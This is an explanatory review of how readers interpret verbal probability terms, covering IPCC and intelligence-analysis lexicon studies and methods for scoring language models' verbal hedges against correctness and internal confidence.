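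The 33% median for "very unlikely" is suspiciously high, because participants in Kucharski's quiz gave "highly unlikely" a median of 5%. One of the three test sentences was a double negative, which stated that heat waves and other extremes were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. Someone who overlooked the "not" might answer 90% for that sentence and 5% for the other two, which averages 33%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, which counts against this explanation. Still, two of the three sentences with "unlikely" were also double negatives, and plainer sentences would have made a better test.

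#### One end of the range or both

The IPCC's 2007 table defined "very likely" only as "over 90%". Readers who see a single figure may stay too close to it, so this definition could itself lead them to interpret "very likely" as about 90%. The range "90–100%" gives them a second figure, at the top of the scale.

The group with narrower ranges provides some indirect evidence that stating both ends of a range helps, because a narrow range has to state both. Its members gave a median width of 11 points for "very likely", compared with 23 points in the group that saw the IPCC's ranges. Across all terms, 39% of their ranges lay inside the official ones, compared with 22% in the other group, so fewer stretched towards the middle of the scale. But their best estimates were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin. The experiment also can't separate the effect of stating both ends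 from the effect of a narrower range. The 2010 guidance gives both ends of every range, but readers have to turn to the table to see them unless the sentence includes them.

### Larger and more varied samples

Budescu, Por and Broomell ran a similar experiment with a nationally representative US sample. They used two sentences for each term and asked only for a best estimate, which kept the questionnaire short and let more people take part. Readers' interpretations were again regressive. The combined format made the terms more distinct from one another, reduced disagreement between readers and brought their answers closer to the guidelines.

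The main analysis left out answers of exactly 0% or 100%. That would tend to make readers' interpretations look closer to 50% than they were, because 100% is a correct answer for "very likely". When the researchers included these answers, the combined format still separated the terms best.

The largest study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, as Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group had the official table, while the other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and showing the range beside each term improved agreement with the guidelines.

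Readers who give these interpretations may often be using the word as they normally do, although calling the interpretations "regressive" can suggest that they start from the right meaning and then move towards the middle. In the Australian and British samples, Budescu reports a consistency rate of 26% for the IPCC's ranges, compared with about 40% for ranges based on what US participants said the words meant in everyday use. The combined format works in either case, because it tells readers what the IPCC means.

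### The influence of climate beliefs

In the US survey, interpretations of the probability terms varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The 2009 experiment also measured attitudes, with questionnaires on the environment, the causes of climate change and the free market, but found no consistent pattern. Participants in that experiment who were more concerned about the climate tended to give higher values for "very likely", but not for the other terms. The US survey is better evidence on this point because its sample represented the whole country, not just a university community.

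One explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people interpret evidence so as to protect a conclusion they favour. Someone who opposes climate regulation might read "very likely" as 65% because a higher number would be unwelcome. But the same pattern can arise without any such motive. Readers may average a word's meaning with their own prior estimate, as they do with base rates. Suppose two people take "very likely" to mean 90% on its own and give that meaning a weight of 0.75. If one had put the chance of an event at 90% and the other at 20%, their readings will be

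0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 90% = 90%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%

They follow the same rule and differ only in what they believed beforehand. A correlation between beliefs and interpretations can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change what people want to be true without changing how probable they think it is.

In the US survey, the combined format helped people regardless of their ideology or environmental views. This is encouraging, since a format that helped only those who already accept climate science would widen the gap between them and sceptics. But if it helped both groups equally, it would have moved them towards the official ranges without narrowing that gap.

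### British and Chinese readers

The IPCC publishes its assessment reports in six languages, so its terms have to keep their meaning in translation. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, gave the seven main terms, without context, to 110 first-year psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong province in China. The Chinese students saw the terms from the IPCC's Chinese edition.

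That edition mistranslated "unlikely" as a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation for the rest of their analysis.

The Chinese students' answers were still much closer to 50% than the British students' were. For terms other than "about as likely as not", their readings averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 32 for the British students. The Chinese students' median was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". Only 6% of them put all seven terms in the IPCC's order, compared with 37% of the British students. Two British students gave a number inside the official range for every term, but no Chinese students did.

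Harris and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park in London and 105 in a park in Jinan, the capital of Shandong. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were the same as before. British readers did worse than the students had, and only 20% put the terms in the right order. One was overheard reasoning that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. For "very unlikely", the Chinese readers were closer to the IPCC's meaning than the British were.

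The two groups read different words, so these results don't show that Chinese readers are less able to interpret probabilities. The Chinese term for "likely" may be weaker in ordinary use than the English one. If so, a better translation could remove part of the difference, as it did for "unlikely". Numbers avoid this problem because they need no translation. In the 25-sample study, the combined format made readings more similar across languages.

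### The case for keeping the scale

A defender of the scale could reply that it is meant mainly for government officials rather than the general public. The IPCC's 195 member governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026, *Background material*). Officials who take part have more reason to learn the definitions than someone who reads eight sentences in a survey. The experiments described here recruited students and members of the public, so they can't show whether officials read the terms correctly.

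The scale may also improve the report itself, because authors choosing between "likely" and "very likely" have to decide whether the evidence supports a probability of at least 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also require a "traceable account" of how authors judged the evidence. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

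Shared terms also make findings easier to compare. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the group working on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on reducing emissions only described the evidence and the level of agreement. The 2010 guidance gave all three groups the same system.

Report authors follow the guidance on uncertainty language unevenly. In Kause and colleagues' survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, but only about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers said the same. One expert complained of "being shoehorned" into language poorly suited to human choices and values. If authors disagree about what "likely" means when confidence is only medium, two chapters can use the same words for different judgments.

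Researchers could test the discipline argument directly by checking how often "likely" and "very likely" findings turn out to be true, as Mandel and Barnes did for Canadian intelligence forecasts. Many IPCC projections concern conditions decades away, so such a test could cover only some of them now.

If the scale does make authors more disciplined, that is a reason to keep shared definitions, but authors can still include the numbers in the sentence. An author who has already decided that a finding belongs in the 66–100% range can print the range without making any further judgment. Budescu recommends doing this every time and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. He also recommends changing the ranges to match ordinary usage. That would have a greater drawback, because "very likely" would no longer mean what it meant in earlier reports, and readers would have to check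 which definitions applied before comparing them.

The IPCC does not appear to have revised the guidance for its seventh assessment. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the assessment's first draft on physical science for August to October. Skea and colleagues, writing for IPCC workshops in February 2026, still cite the 2010 note as the source for confidence statements. One of the workshops was due to consider how systematic reviews, which find and assess studies by a fixed method, could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. A preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, proposes using these reviews to assign confidence levels to findings about whether climate policies have worked. The proposal concerns the confidence scale and would not give readers a number for "likely".

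## Deriving a word-to-number table from readers' judgments

Budescu recommends moving the IPCC's ranges closer to ordinary usage, which requires a way to turn many readers' different answers into one range per word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tested two methods in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Small committees of experts had written most existing lexicons from their own sense of the words. Ho and colleagues instead asked people what the words meant and looked for the boundaries that best fit their answers.

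### Finding the cut-offs

Both methods need a list of words in order of strength and a sample of readers who give a lowest, best and highest probability for each word. The ranges assigned to the words have to cover the whole probability scale without overlapping, so the methods only have to determine where one word's range ends and the next begins.

The *peak-value method* uses only the best estimates:

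1. Round each best estimate to the nearest 5%.
2. For each word, count how many readers gave each value.
3. Put the cut-off between two neighbouring words where their counts cross, so that each word gets the values at which it was the more common answer.

The *membership-function method* uses the curves that show how well each probability fits a word:

1. Draw a triangular curve for each reader and word. With a lowest value L, a best estimate B and a highest value U, the membership of probability p is (p − L) / (B − L) between L and B, (U − p) / (U − B) between B and U, and 0 everywhere else.
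2. Average the readers' curves for each word at every multiple of 5%.
3. Put the cut-off where the average curves of two neighbouring words cross.

Suppose four readers give these lowest, best and highest values (the figures are invented):

| Reader | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, **50**, 70% | 50, **70**, 90% |
| B | 40, **60**, 100% | 60, **80**, 100% |
| C | 40, **60**, 100% | 70, **80**, 90% |
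| D | 50, **70**, 90% | 80, **90**, 100% |

The peak-value method uses only the best estimates, shown in bold. All those below 70% are for "likely", and all those above 70% are for "very likely". Each word has one at exactly 70%, so the cut-off is 70%.

The membership-function method uses the average of the readers' values. Reader B's curve for "likely" falls from 1 at 60% to 0 at 100%, so its value at 75% is (100 − 75) / (100 − 60) = 0.625. Reader C's value is also 0.625, A's is 0 and D's is 0.75, so the average is 0.5.

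| Average membership | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| "Very likely" | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The curves cross at 75%. This cut-off is higher than the first because B and C would accept "likely" for chances well above their best estimates, which the peak-value method does not take into account.

The peak-value method does have a mathematical advantage. Let F(c) be the share of best estimates for the weaker word that fall below a cut-off c, and G(c) the same share for the stronger word. The two words' consistency rates (the share of best estimates inside each word's range) then depend on c through

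F(c) + 1 − G(c)

Raising c increases this sum as long as the weaker word is the more common answer at c, and decreases it afterwards. The sum is therefore highest where the two distributions cross. Apart from small rounding effects, no other cut-offs can give a higher average consistency rate for the readers who supplied the data, so the membership-function method can do better only with new readers or in a new setting.

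### Climate terms

For their first study, Ho and colleagues reanalysed Budescu and colleagues' 24-country survey on IPCC terms. They derived the ranges from how about 340 Americans interpreted four words without context. They then tested the ranges on British and Australian readers who had seen the same words in sentences from an IPCC report and had access to the IPCC's own table.

| | IPCC | Peak value | Membership function |
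|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| **Consistency rate, UK** | 27% | 44% | 50% |
| **Consistency rate, Australia** | 25% | 41% | 45% |

The averages in the paper's text are inconsistent with its table. The text gives averages across the two countries of 40% for the peak-value method and 43% for the membership-function method, but each is lower than the table's rate for that method in either country, which is impossible for an average. The rates above are therefore taken from the table.

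The derived ranges are wider than the IPCC's and so easier to hit, but that explains little of the improvement. Someone who picked a percentage uniformly at random would land in the right range 25% of the time with either derived lexicon and 22% of the time with the IPCC's. Readers' answers fell in the derived ranges much more often than chance, but only slightly more often in the IPCC's ranges, even though readers could look up the IPCC's.

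A more serious problem is that both methods include 50% in the range for "likely". None of the four words means an even chance, so one of them has to cover the middle of the scale. A reader who answers "50%" to everything, perhaps to mean "I don't know", would have a consistency rate of 25% with either derived lexicon and zero with the IPCC's.

This range also accounts for all of the membership-function method's advantage over the peak-value method. The membership-function ranges for the other three words are the same or narrower, so they can't have included any additional answers. The British average rose from 44% to 50%, so the consistency rate for "likely" must have risen by about 24 points. But a scientist using the resulting table would call a 45% chance "likely", even though the event will probably not happen.

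### Intelligence terms

The second study used more phrases and a finer measurement. Thirty-four Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each multiple of 10%, from 0 to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. Ho and colleagues used these ratings to derive two lexicons of ranges, one based on peak values and the other on membership functions, and tested them on 27 British analysts. The membership-function lexicon had an average consistency rate of 79%, compared with 58% for the peak-value lexicon, 53% for the US list and 56% for an older British list from Defence Intelligence.

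The word-by-word results in the supplement by Ho and colleagues make the comparison with the US list look different.

| Term | US range | Derived range | Consistency, US | Consistency, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 0–10% | 0% | 76% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 80% | 76% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–40% | 63% | 63% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | 40–50% | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
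| Probably | 55–80% | 50–80% | 84% | 68% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 79% | 75% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 90–100% | 12% | 96% |

The derived list's entire advantage comes from the two terms at the ends. The US average on these seven terms is 60%, higher than the published 53%. The published figure seems to include "realistic possibility", which is not on the US list and had a rate of 4%.

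The rating scale may partly explain even the result at the ends. An analyst who can rate only multiples of 10% can't directly choose a value from 1% to 5%. Ho and colleagues averaged the values when someone's curve had several equal peaks, so an analyst could reach 5% only by rating 0% and 10% equally highly. The British analysts did a similar task, and if their scale had the same steps, it was almost impossible for their answers to fall within the US ranges for "remote chance" and "almost certain".

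Another error, in the other direction, makes the derived list look worse. Its range for "probably" contains the whole US range, so its rate can't be lower than the US list's if both were scored the same way. Answers of exactly 80% probably counted as correct for the US list but not for the derived one. Correcting this would make the two lists about equally good in the middle of the scale.

Ho and colleagues also tried a shorter list without "remote chance" and "almost certain". The US ranges then averaged 81%, compared with 79% and 78% for the derived lists. But without those terms, the US list has no word for chances below 5% or above 95%, whereas the derived ranges expand to cover them.

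For most terms, the British analysts' answers were closer to the US list than to their own organisation's. Defence Intelligence defined "probable" as 55–70%, but only 24% of readings of the word fell in that range. This is better evidence for testing a lexicon on its users than the 79% average, because the British list failed on ordinary words, and the analysts could easily have chosen its ranges for them.

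### Agreement, precision and extreme probabilities

A lexicon with one word covering 0–100% would have a perfect consistency rate, but readers would learn nothing from it. Adding words narrows the ranges and makes the message more precise, but it also gives readers more ways to disagree with the table. The consistency rate measures only agreement, so we can't use it alone to decide how many words a lexicon should have.

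The loss of precision matters most at the ends of the scale. In the derived climate lexicon, "very unlikely" covers both a 1% and a 14% chance of a dam failing, although the second is 14 times as high. Reading 1% as 7.5%, the middle of the range, adds only about 0.004 to the Brier score, but the difference between 1% and 14% would matter much more to an engineer deciding whether to evacuate a valley.

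It is hard to derive separate words for such cases from readers' judgments. The Canadian analysts' curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically indistinguishable, as were those for "very likely" and "almost certain". On average, the best-fitting probability for "remote chance" was slightly higher than for "very unlikely". The full derived list still gives these two terms separate ranges, based on very small differences between the curves.

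Near-synonyms distort the peak-value method in particular. With "almost certain" on the list, the method limited "very likely" to 75–80%, a range that contained only 29% of the British analysts' readings of the phrase. Without "almost certain", the range widened to 75–100% and contained 83% of the same readings, because the range the method gives a phrase depends on which other phrases are on the list.

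Some words should be left off the list because readers split into groups that interpret them differently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), readings of "possible" split between values near zero and values near 50%. If half of the readers' curves peak at 5% and the other half at 50%, the average curve has two peaks. The word could then be assigned two separate ranges with another word between them, and a single range would misrepresent one group or both.

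The audience and the subject also matter. Ho and colleagues say there is no universal lexicon, and suggest that "unlikely" may mean something different for a side effect of an ordinary painkiller than for one of an experimental treatment. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) concludes that a translation table is infeasible, partly because each situation would need its own. The survey also found that people who regularly make and communicate probability estimates agree no better than others on what the phrases mean.

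Pooling older studies hides these differences. To compare language models with people, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combined published interpretations of each phrase into a single number. It used averages from some studies, the midpoint of the middle half of answers from another, and ratings on a 1–7 scale converted to probabilities. It then weighted these partly by each study's "prominence". The table assigns 99% to "definite", about four points above Vogel and colleagues' pooled mean. Such a table is convenient for scoring, but it has no ranges, and its numbers don't describe any particular group of readers.

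### A larger sample of ordinary readers

Wintle and colleagues repeated both methods with 809 members of the public, who gave their own lowest, best and highest values for all seven US terms. The two methods produced similar lexicons, and both matched the US list reasonably well, almost perfectly for "roughly even chance". The public placed "likely" and "unlikely" somewhat further from 50% than the official list does, with mean best estimates of 75% and 22%, and placed "almost certainly" and "almost no chance" closer to 50%.

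Many of these people had just seen some of the US ranges in the main experiment, which could have influenced their answers. However, Wintle and colleagues found no significant differences between them and the group that had seen only words.

This result is consistent with the word-by-word figures for the British analysts. Together they weaken the case for replacing the US list, because its middle terms already fit both groups' judgments. The IPCC's table fits its readers' judgments much worse, so new ranges would improve it more.

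### Teaching readers or changing the table

If readers misunderstand an organisation's probability phrases, it can teach them its table of definitions or change the table to match how they already interpret the phrases. Teaching worked poorly in Mandel and Irwin's experiment with the NATO definitions. Participants who scored lower on a numeracy test also interpreted the phrases less in line with the definitions, so replacing numbers with defined phrases doesn't remove the difficulty for people who have trouble with numbers.

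A new table helps readers only if writers choose their words by it. In the climate study, the consistency rates rose because the ranges used for scoring had changed, while readers' answers stayed the same. Under the new table, a scientist who puts a chance at 80% would have to write "very likely" instead of the IPCC's "likely". Neither study tested whether writers would do this. Even if they did, about half of the British readings would still fall outside the intended range.

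Any table built from people's answers assumes that they know how they use these words, which Wintle and colleagues question. They also point out that average answers are never extreme enough at the ends of the scale, so an organisation may have to reserve some words for extreme probabilities, whatever readers take those words to mean. But a long list is hard to remember, and people asked to produce their own probability words usually come up with only five or six.

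Ranges that share a boundary cause problems for writers under either approach. Mandel and Irwin give the example of an analyst who estimates a 75–85% chance, which straddles "likely" and "very likely" on the US list. The analyst has to choose one, and the reader can't tell that the other fit almost as well.

Two of the researchers who helped derive the lexicons later became more sceptical of word lists in general. Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu (2021), in *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively*, conclude that lists with numerical ranges are an ineffective way to communicate uncertainty. They add that an organisation determined to have such a list should fit it to the people who will use it. Ho and colleagues had already recommended printing numbers beside the words.

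When a sentence also gives the number in brackets, the choice of table matters less. A table fitted to readers' judgments still helps readers who skip the brackets, and it makes the word less likely to conflict with the number for those who read both. Neither study found a word that readers would understand to mean a 1% chance, so a writer has to state that number.

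## How to score a model's uncertainty words

Researchers can also use a word-to-number table to score a language model's hedges. If they convert "likely" to 0.70, for example, they can calculate a Brier score or an expected calibration error (ECE) as if the model had stated percentages. The result depends on the conversion as well as the hedges.

### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure has three steps:

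1. Separate the answer into claims and find the hedge attached to each. In "The bridge opened in 1932. I think it closed in 1998, but I'm not certain", the first claim has no hedge and the second has two.
2. Convert each hedge to a number, or to a distribution of numbers.
3. Compare the result with whether the claim is correct, which measures calibration, or with the model's internal confidence, which measures faithfulness.

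Finding the hedges is the easy part. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, researchers used a language model to extract them and checked 300 samples by hand. In those samples, the model had found every hedge, and 97% of those it reported were real. They also counted "no hedge" as a marker, since a plain statement conveys confidence too.

A scoring method needs a rule for refusals. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) excluded refusals from the score. Their models declined about 1% of questions normally and 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. If the declined questions are the hardest, the score covers only the easier ones.

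### Tables, classifiers, judges and readers

A fixed table is the easiest way to convert uncertainty phrases into numbers, and anyone can check it, but it covers only the phrases on its list. When Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write English answers with varying confidence, about a third of the answers contained none of the hedge terms in a standard linguistic list. Some of these presumably expressed certainty, but others may have hedged in phrases that few tables include, such as "I'd lean towards B".

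A trained classifier can handle wording that nobody listed in advance. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five people rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. Four language models had written the sentences at different levels of confidence. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the ratings and compared it with larger models acting as judges. Some judges received a short request for a score, and others received a longer prompt by Yona and colleagues. The errors below are square roots of the published mean squared errors, and the costs are for one run through a set of factual questions.

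| Converter | Typical error | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on people's ratings | 7 points | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Classifier trained on preset confidence levels | 9 points | near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 14 points | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| GPT-5, longer prompt | 17 points | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini, longer prompt | 20 points | $0.67 | 551 seconds |

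Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for the level a sentence was meant to express, which left 12,762 of 50,000. They then tested the converters on the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. The classifier had learned from ratings that passed the same filter, so the test favoured it. The filter also removed much of the disagreement that a real audience would show.

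The human raters and the model judges also worked from different examples. The raters' instructions gave "I believe" a score of 60 out of 100, while the judges' longer prompt gave "I think" 0.8 out of 1. Refusals scored 0 in the instructions and 1 in the prompt. Eleven of the test sentences expressed complete uncertainty, and scoring them all at 100 instead of 0 would add about 68 to the mean squared error. GPT-5's error was 278 with the longer prompt and 183 with the short one, so the scoring of refusals alone could explain much of the difference, unless the researchers corrected for it.

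Language-model judges match people's ratings better on some texts than on others. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* averaged the ratings of several language models and found a correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings on Tao and colleagues' benchmark. On 800 texts of varying length, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found a correlation of 0.68 for the best of eight judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.55 for GPT-5. At a correlation of 0.68, the judge's ratings account for less than half of the variance in people's ratings. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant error, because a judge that reads every hedge 15 points too high can still have a correlation of 1.

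Human readers are the standard for the other converters. They are too slow to rate every answer a model produces, but a small panel can rate a sample. Terranova and colleagues paid each reader £10 to rate 80 expressions.

### Letting a model judge how people read

Using a language model to judge a model's hedges is partly circular. Researchers want to know whether people would understand the hedges, but the judge may interpret them the way the scored model uses them. Suppose a model writes "likely" when it is 90% confident, and the judge also maps "likely" to 90%. The model gets a perfect score, even though readers who take the word to mean 70% would underestimate its confidence by 20 points.

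*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) suggests how large this effect can be. In one experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered science questions and chose a phrase to express their confidence in each answer. The models' ECE was between 0.19 and 0.22 when the phrases' meanings came from a survey of people, and between 0.09 and 0.13 when GPT-4o had generated both the phrases and their meanings.

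Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's own meanings work better than people's. That is true if a computer reads the hedges, but a person who reads "probably" doesn't know GPT-4o's definition of it. The higher error, measured with people's meanings, is therefore closer to what a person would experience. However, the two lists contained different phrases, so the different meanings may not explain all of the difference in error.

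Researchers can test a judge's scores against people's ratings, but the result depends on the setup. Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers to include phrases from the University of Illinois survey, and their judge's average score for each phrase broadly agreed with the survey. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check with 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 for the original scoring setup. A new prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.67. *MetaFaith* does not list the original judge, Gemini Ultra, among its models, so the low figure may partly reflect a change of judge.

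In a later test of the new setup on 16 survey phrases, the judge's mean score for every phrase was within eight points of the human median, but averaging 110 sentences per phrase cancels out much of the error on individual sentences. The survey has also been online since 2019, so the judge may have been trained on its results. A better test would use hedges that the scored model writes, rated by new readers.

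Judge models also get retired. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash as its judge because Google was retiring it. Scores from the old and new judges are comparable only if someone runs both on the same answers.

### Decisiveness against agreement

Yona and colleagues designed the most widely used measure of faithfulness. For each claim A in a response, *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on the response. Confidence comes from asking the model the same question k more times, in their case 20, and checking how many of the new answers contradict the claim:

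confidence(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / k

The faithfulness of a response with n claims is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|

If six of 20 new answers contradict a claim, the model's confidence is 0.7. Stating the claim with "almost certainly", which has a decisiveness of 0.95, gives a faithfulness of 0.75. A hedge with a decisiveness of 0.45 gives the same score, because the measure penalizes too much hedging and too little equally.

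A simple average of faithfulness over all responses would favour confident models. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which could be 0.8 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin and give every bin equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. One drawback is that a low-confidence bin with only a few responses counts as much as a bin with hundreds.

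They tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works, while Natural Questions consists of real search queries. The table shows the range of cMFG scores across the models.

| Instruction to the model | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Be less specific when unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
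| Hedge when unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge when unsure, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all, even when their answers varied from one attempt to the next. Gemini Ultra had the best result, 0.70, with the plain instruction to hedge. Adding examples reduced it to 0.53.

#### What a score of 0.5 means

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness has nothing to do with its confidence. That is correct for a model that never hedges. But if a model always uses the same decisiveness d, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

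cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This equals 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that added "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would outscore every model in the table, even though its hedges wouldn't help anyone tell good answers from bad. A model that chose its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67.

A rise from 0.54 to 0.70 can therefore come from more hedging, without any improvement in where the hedges go. Yona and colleagues' plots support this reading, since decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in two of their best cases. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models at 0.5–0.7 and takes this as evidence of weak alignment between words and confidence, but scores in that range are also compatible with no alignment at all. Researchers could show which is the case by reporting the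 correlation beside the cMFG.

The score also depends heavily on how people read a plain statement. Tao and colleagues print five ratings for one unhedged sentence, about where two people first met, and they average 78. If readers gave all plain statements 0.78 instead of 1, a model that never hedged would score 0.67 instead of 0.5. One sentence is very little evidence, and the raters were judging how confident it sounded. But how people read plain statements would be worth measuring properly, because the models in this experiment produced almost nothing else by default.

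#### The same instruction, scored against correctness

Tao and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to hedge when unsure, but compared the hedges with whether the answers were correct. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. It barely changed the results for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose ECE went from 0.471 to 0.467 and AUROC from 0.50 to 0.53.

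Tao and colleagues contrast their results with Yona and colleagues' finding that prompting helps little. The two studies used different models, converters and comparisons, so both can be right. A model may hedge on questions it tends to get wrong even if it would give the same wrong answer 20 times. Those hedges improve calibration but reduce measured faithfulness.

### Scoring a phrase as a distribution

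A converter that gives each phrase one number ignores how much readers disagree. In Kucharski's quiz, readings of "realistic possibility" averaged 57% but varied widely. Such a converter would treat it the same as a phrase that everyone reads as 57%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", but their benchmark uses the average.

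Wang and colleagues instead represent each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters that set its centre and its spread. Unlike a membership function, the curve has a total area of 1, so it can describe how readers' numbers are distributed. Ordinary ECE puts each answer in one bin. Their version divides the answer among all the bins, according to how much of its phrase's distribution lies in each. Let wₙₘ be the part of answer n that goes to bin m, let sₙₘ be the average of its distribution within that bin, and let yₙ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

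accuracyₘ = Σₙ wₙₘ yₙ / Σₙ wₙₘ

confidenceₘ = Σₙ wₙₘ sₙₘ / Σₙ wₙₘ

ECE = Σₘ (Σₙ wₙₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If every phrase has only one possible value, each answer falls into a single bin and the formula becomes the ordinary ECE.

Suppose a model uses only the word "likely" and 70% of its answers are correct. Half of its readers take the word to mean 60%, and the other half take it to mean 80%. If "likely" is scored as a single value of 70%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If it is scored as the distribution of readers' interpretations, half of each answer's weight goes to a bin with a confidence of 0.6 and half to a bin with 0.8. The accuracy is 0.7 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.1, which matches the 10 percentage points by which each reader is off.

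The score is less fair if the spread describes the writer. Suppose everyone knows that the model uses "likely" equally often for 60% and 80% chances, and that it is right 60% and 80% of the time in those cases. The formula again gives 0.1, because it uses the same distribution for every "likely" and can't match the higher value to the more probable answers. Wang and colleagues want their distributions to cover both the range that one person means by a phrase and the differences between people. Of these, only the differences between people clearly count as an error when the reader has nothing but the word.

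The method also works for human writers. Wang and colleagues compared hedges in 2,662 chest X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients taken within 12 hours. They took the meanings of the phrases from a survey of 142 radiologists. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote words such as "likely" and underconfident with words such as "possibly". They were generally underconfident about partial collapse of the lung, a common finding, and tended to be overconfident about infection.

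### Seven languages

Terranova and colleagues extended this approach to English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of confidence, and the researchers chose 80 answers per language, 20 from each level. Native speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Their roughly 5,000 judgments covered 560 expressions.

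To fit a Beta distribution to an expression, the researchers calculated what share of each candidate curve fell inside each reader's range, added the logarithms of these shares and chose the curve with the highest total. A curve therefore does well if it covers part of every reader's range. If ten readers all answer 60–80%, a curve that lies entirely between 69% and 71% fits perfectly, because it is inside every range. So a narrow fitted curve can mean that readers agreed with each other, even if each of them found the expression vague.

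| Language | Readers kept | Average range | Expressions with separate groups of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 39–61% | 14% |
| French | 10 | 37–63% | 5% |
| German | 10 | 37–61% | 4% |
| Italian | 10 | 47–69% | 14% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41–66% | 1% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34–60% | 25% |
| Hindi | 7 | 39–68% | 13% |

The last column shows how often the readers' ranges formed two groups with a gap between them, which a single-peaked curve can't represent well. In English, the smaller group was a single reader in eight of the 11 cases. In Japanese, it had at least two readers in eight of the 20 cases, often for expressions with two hedges, such as one meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be A".

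Languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi readers gave low-confidence expressions higher probabilities than most other groups did, and Japanese readers gave high-confidence expressions lower ones. These differences may reflect the wording rather than culture, because each language had its own expressions, all written by GPT-5 mini, and native speakers had not checked them in every language before the survey. For example, the model may have written weaker "high-confidence" sentences in Japanese.

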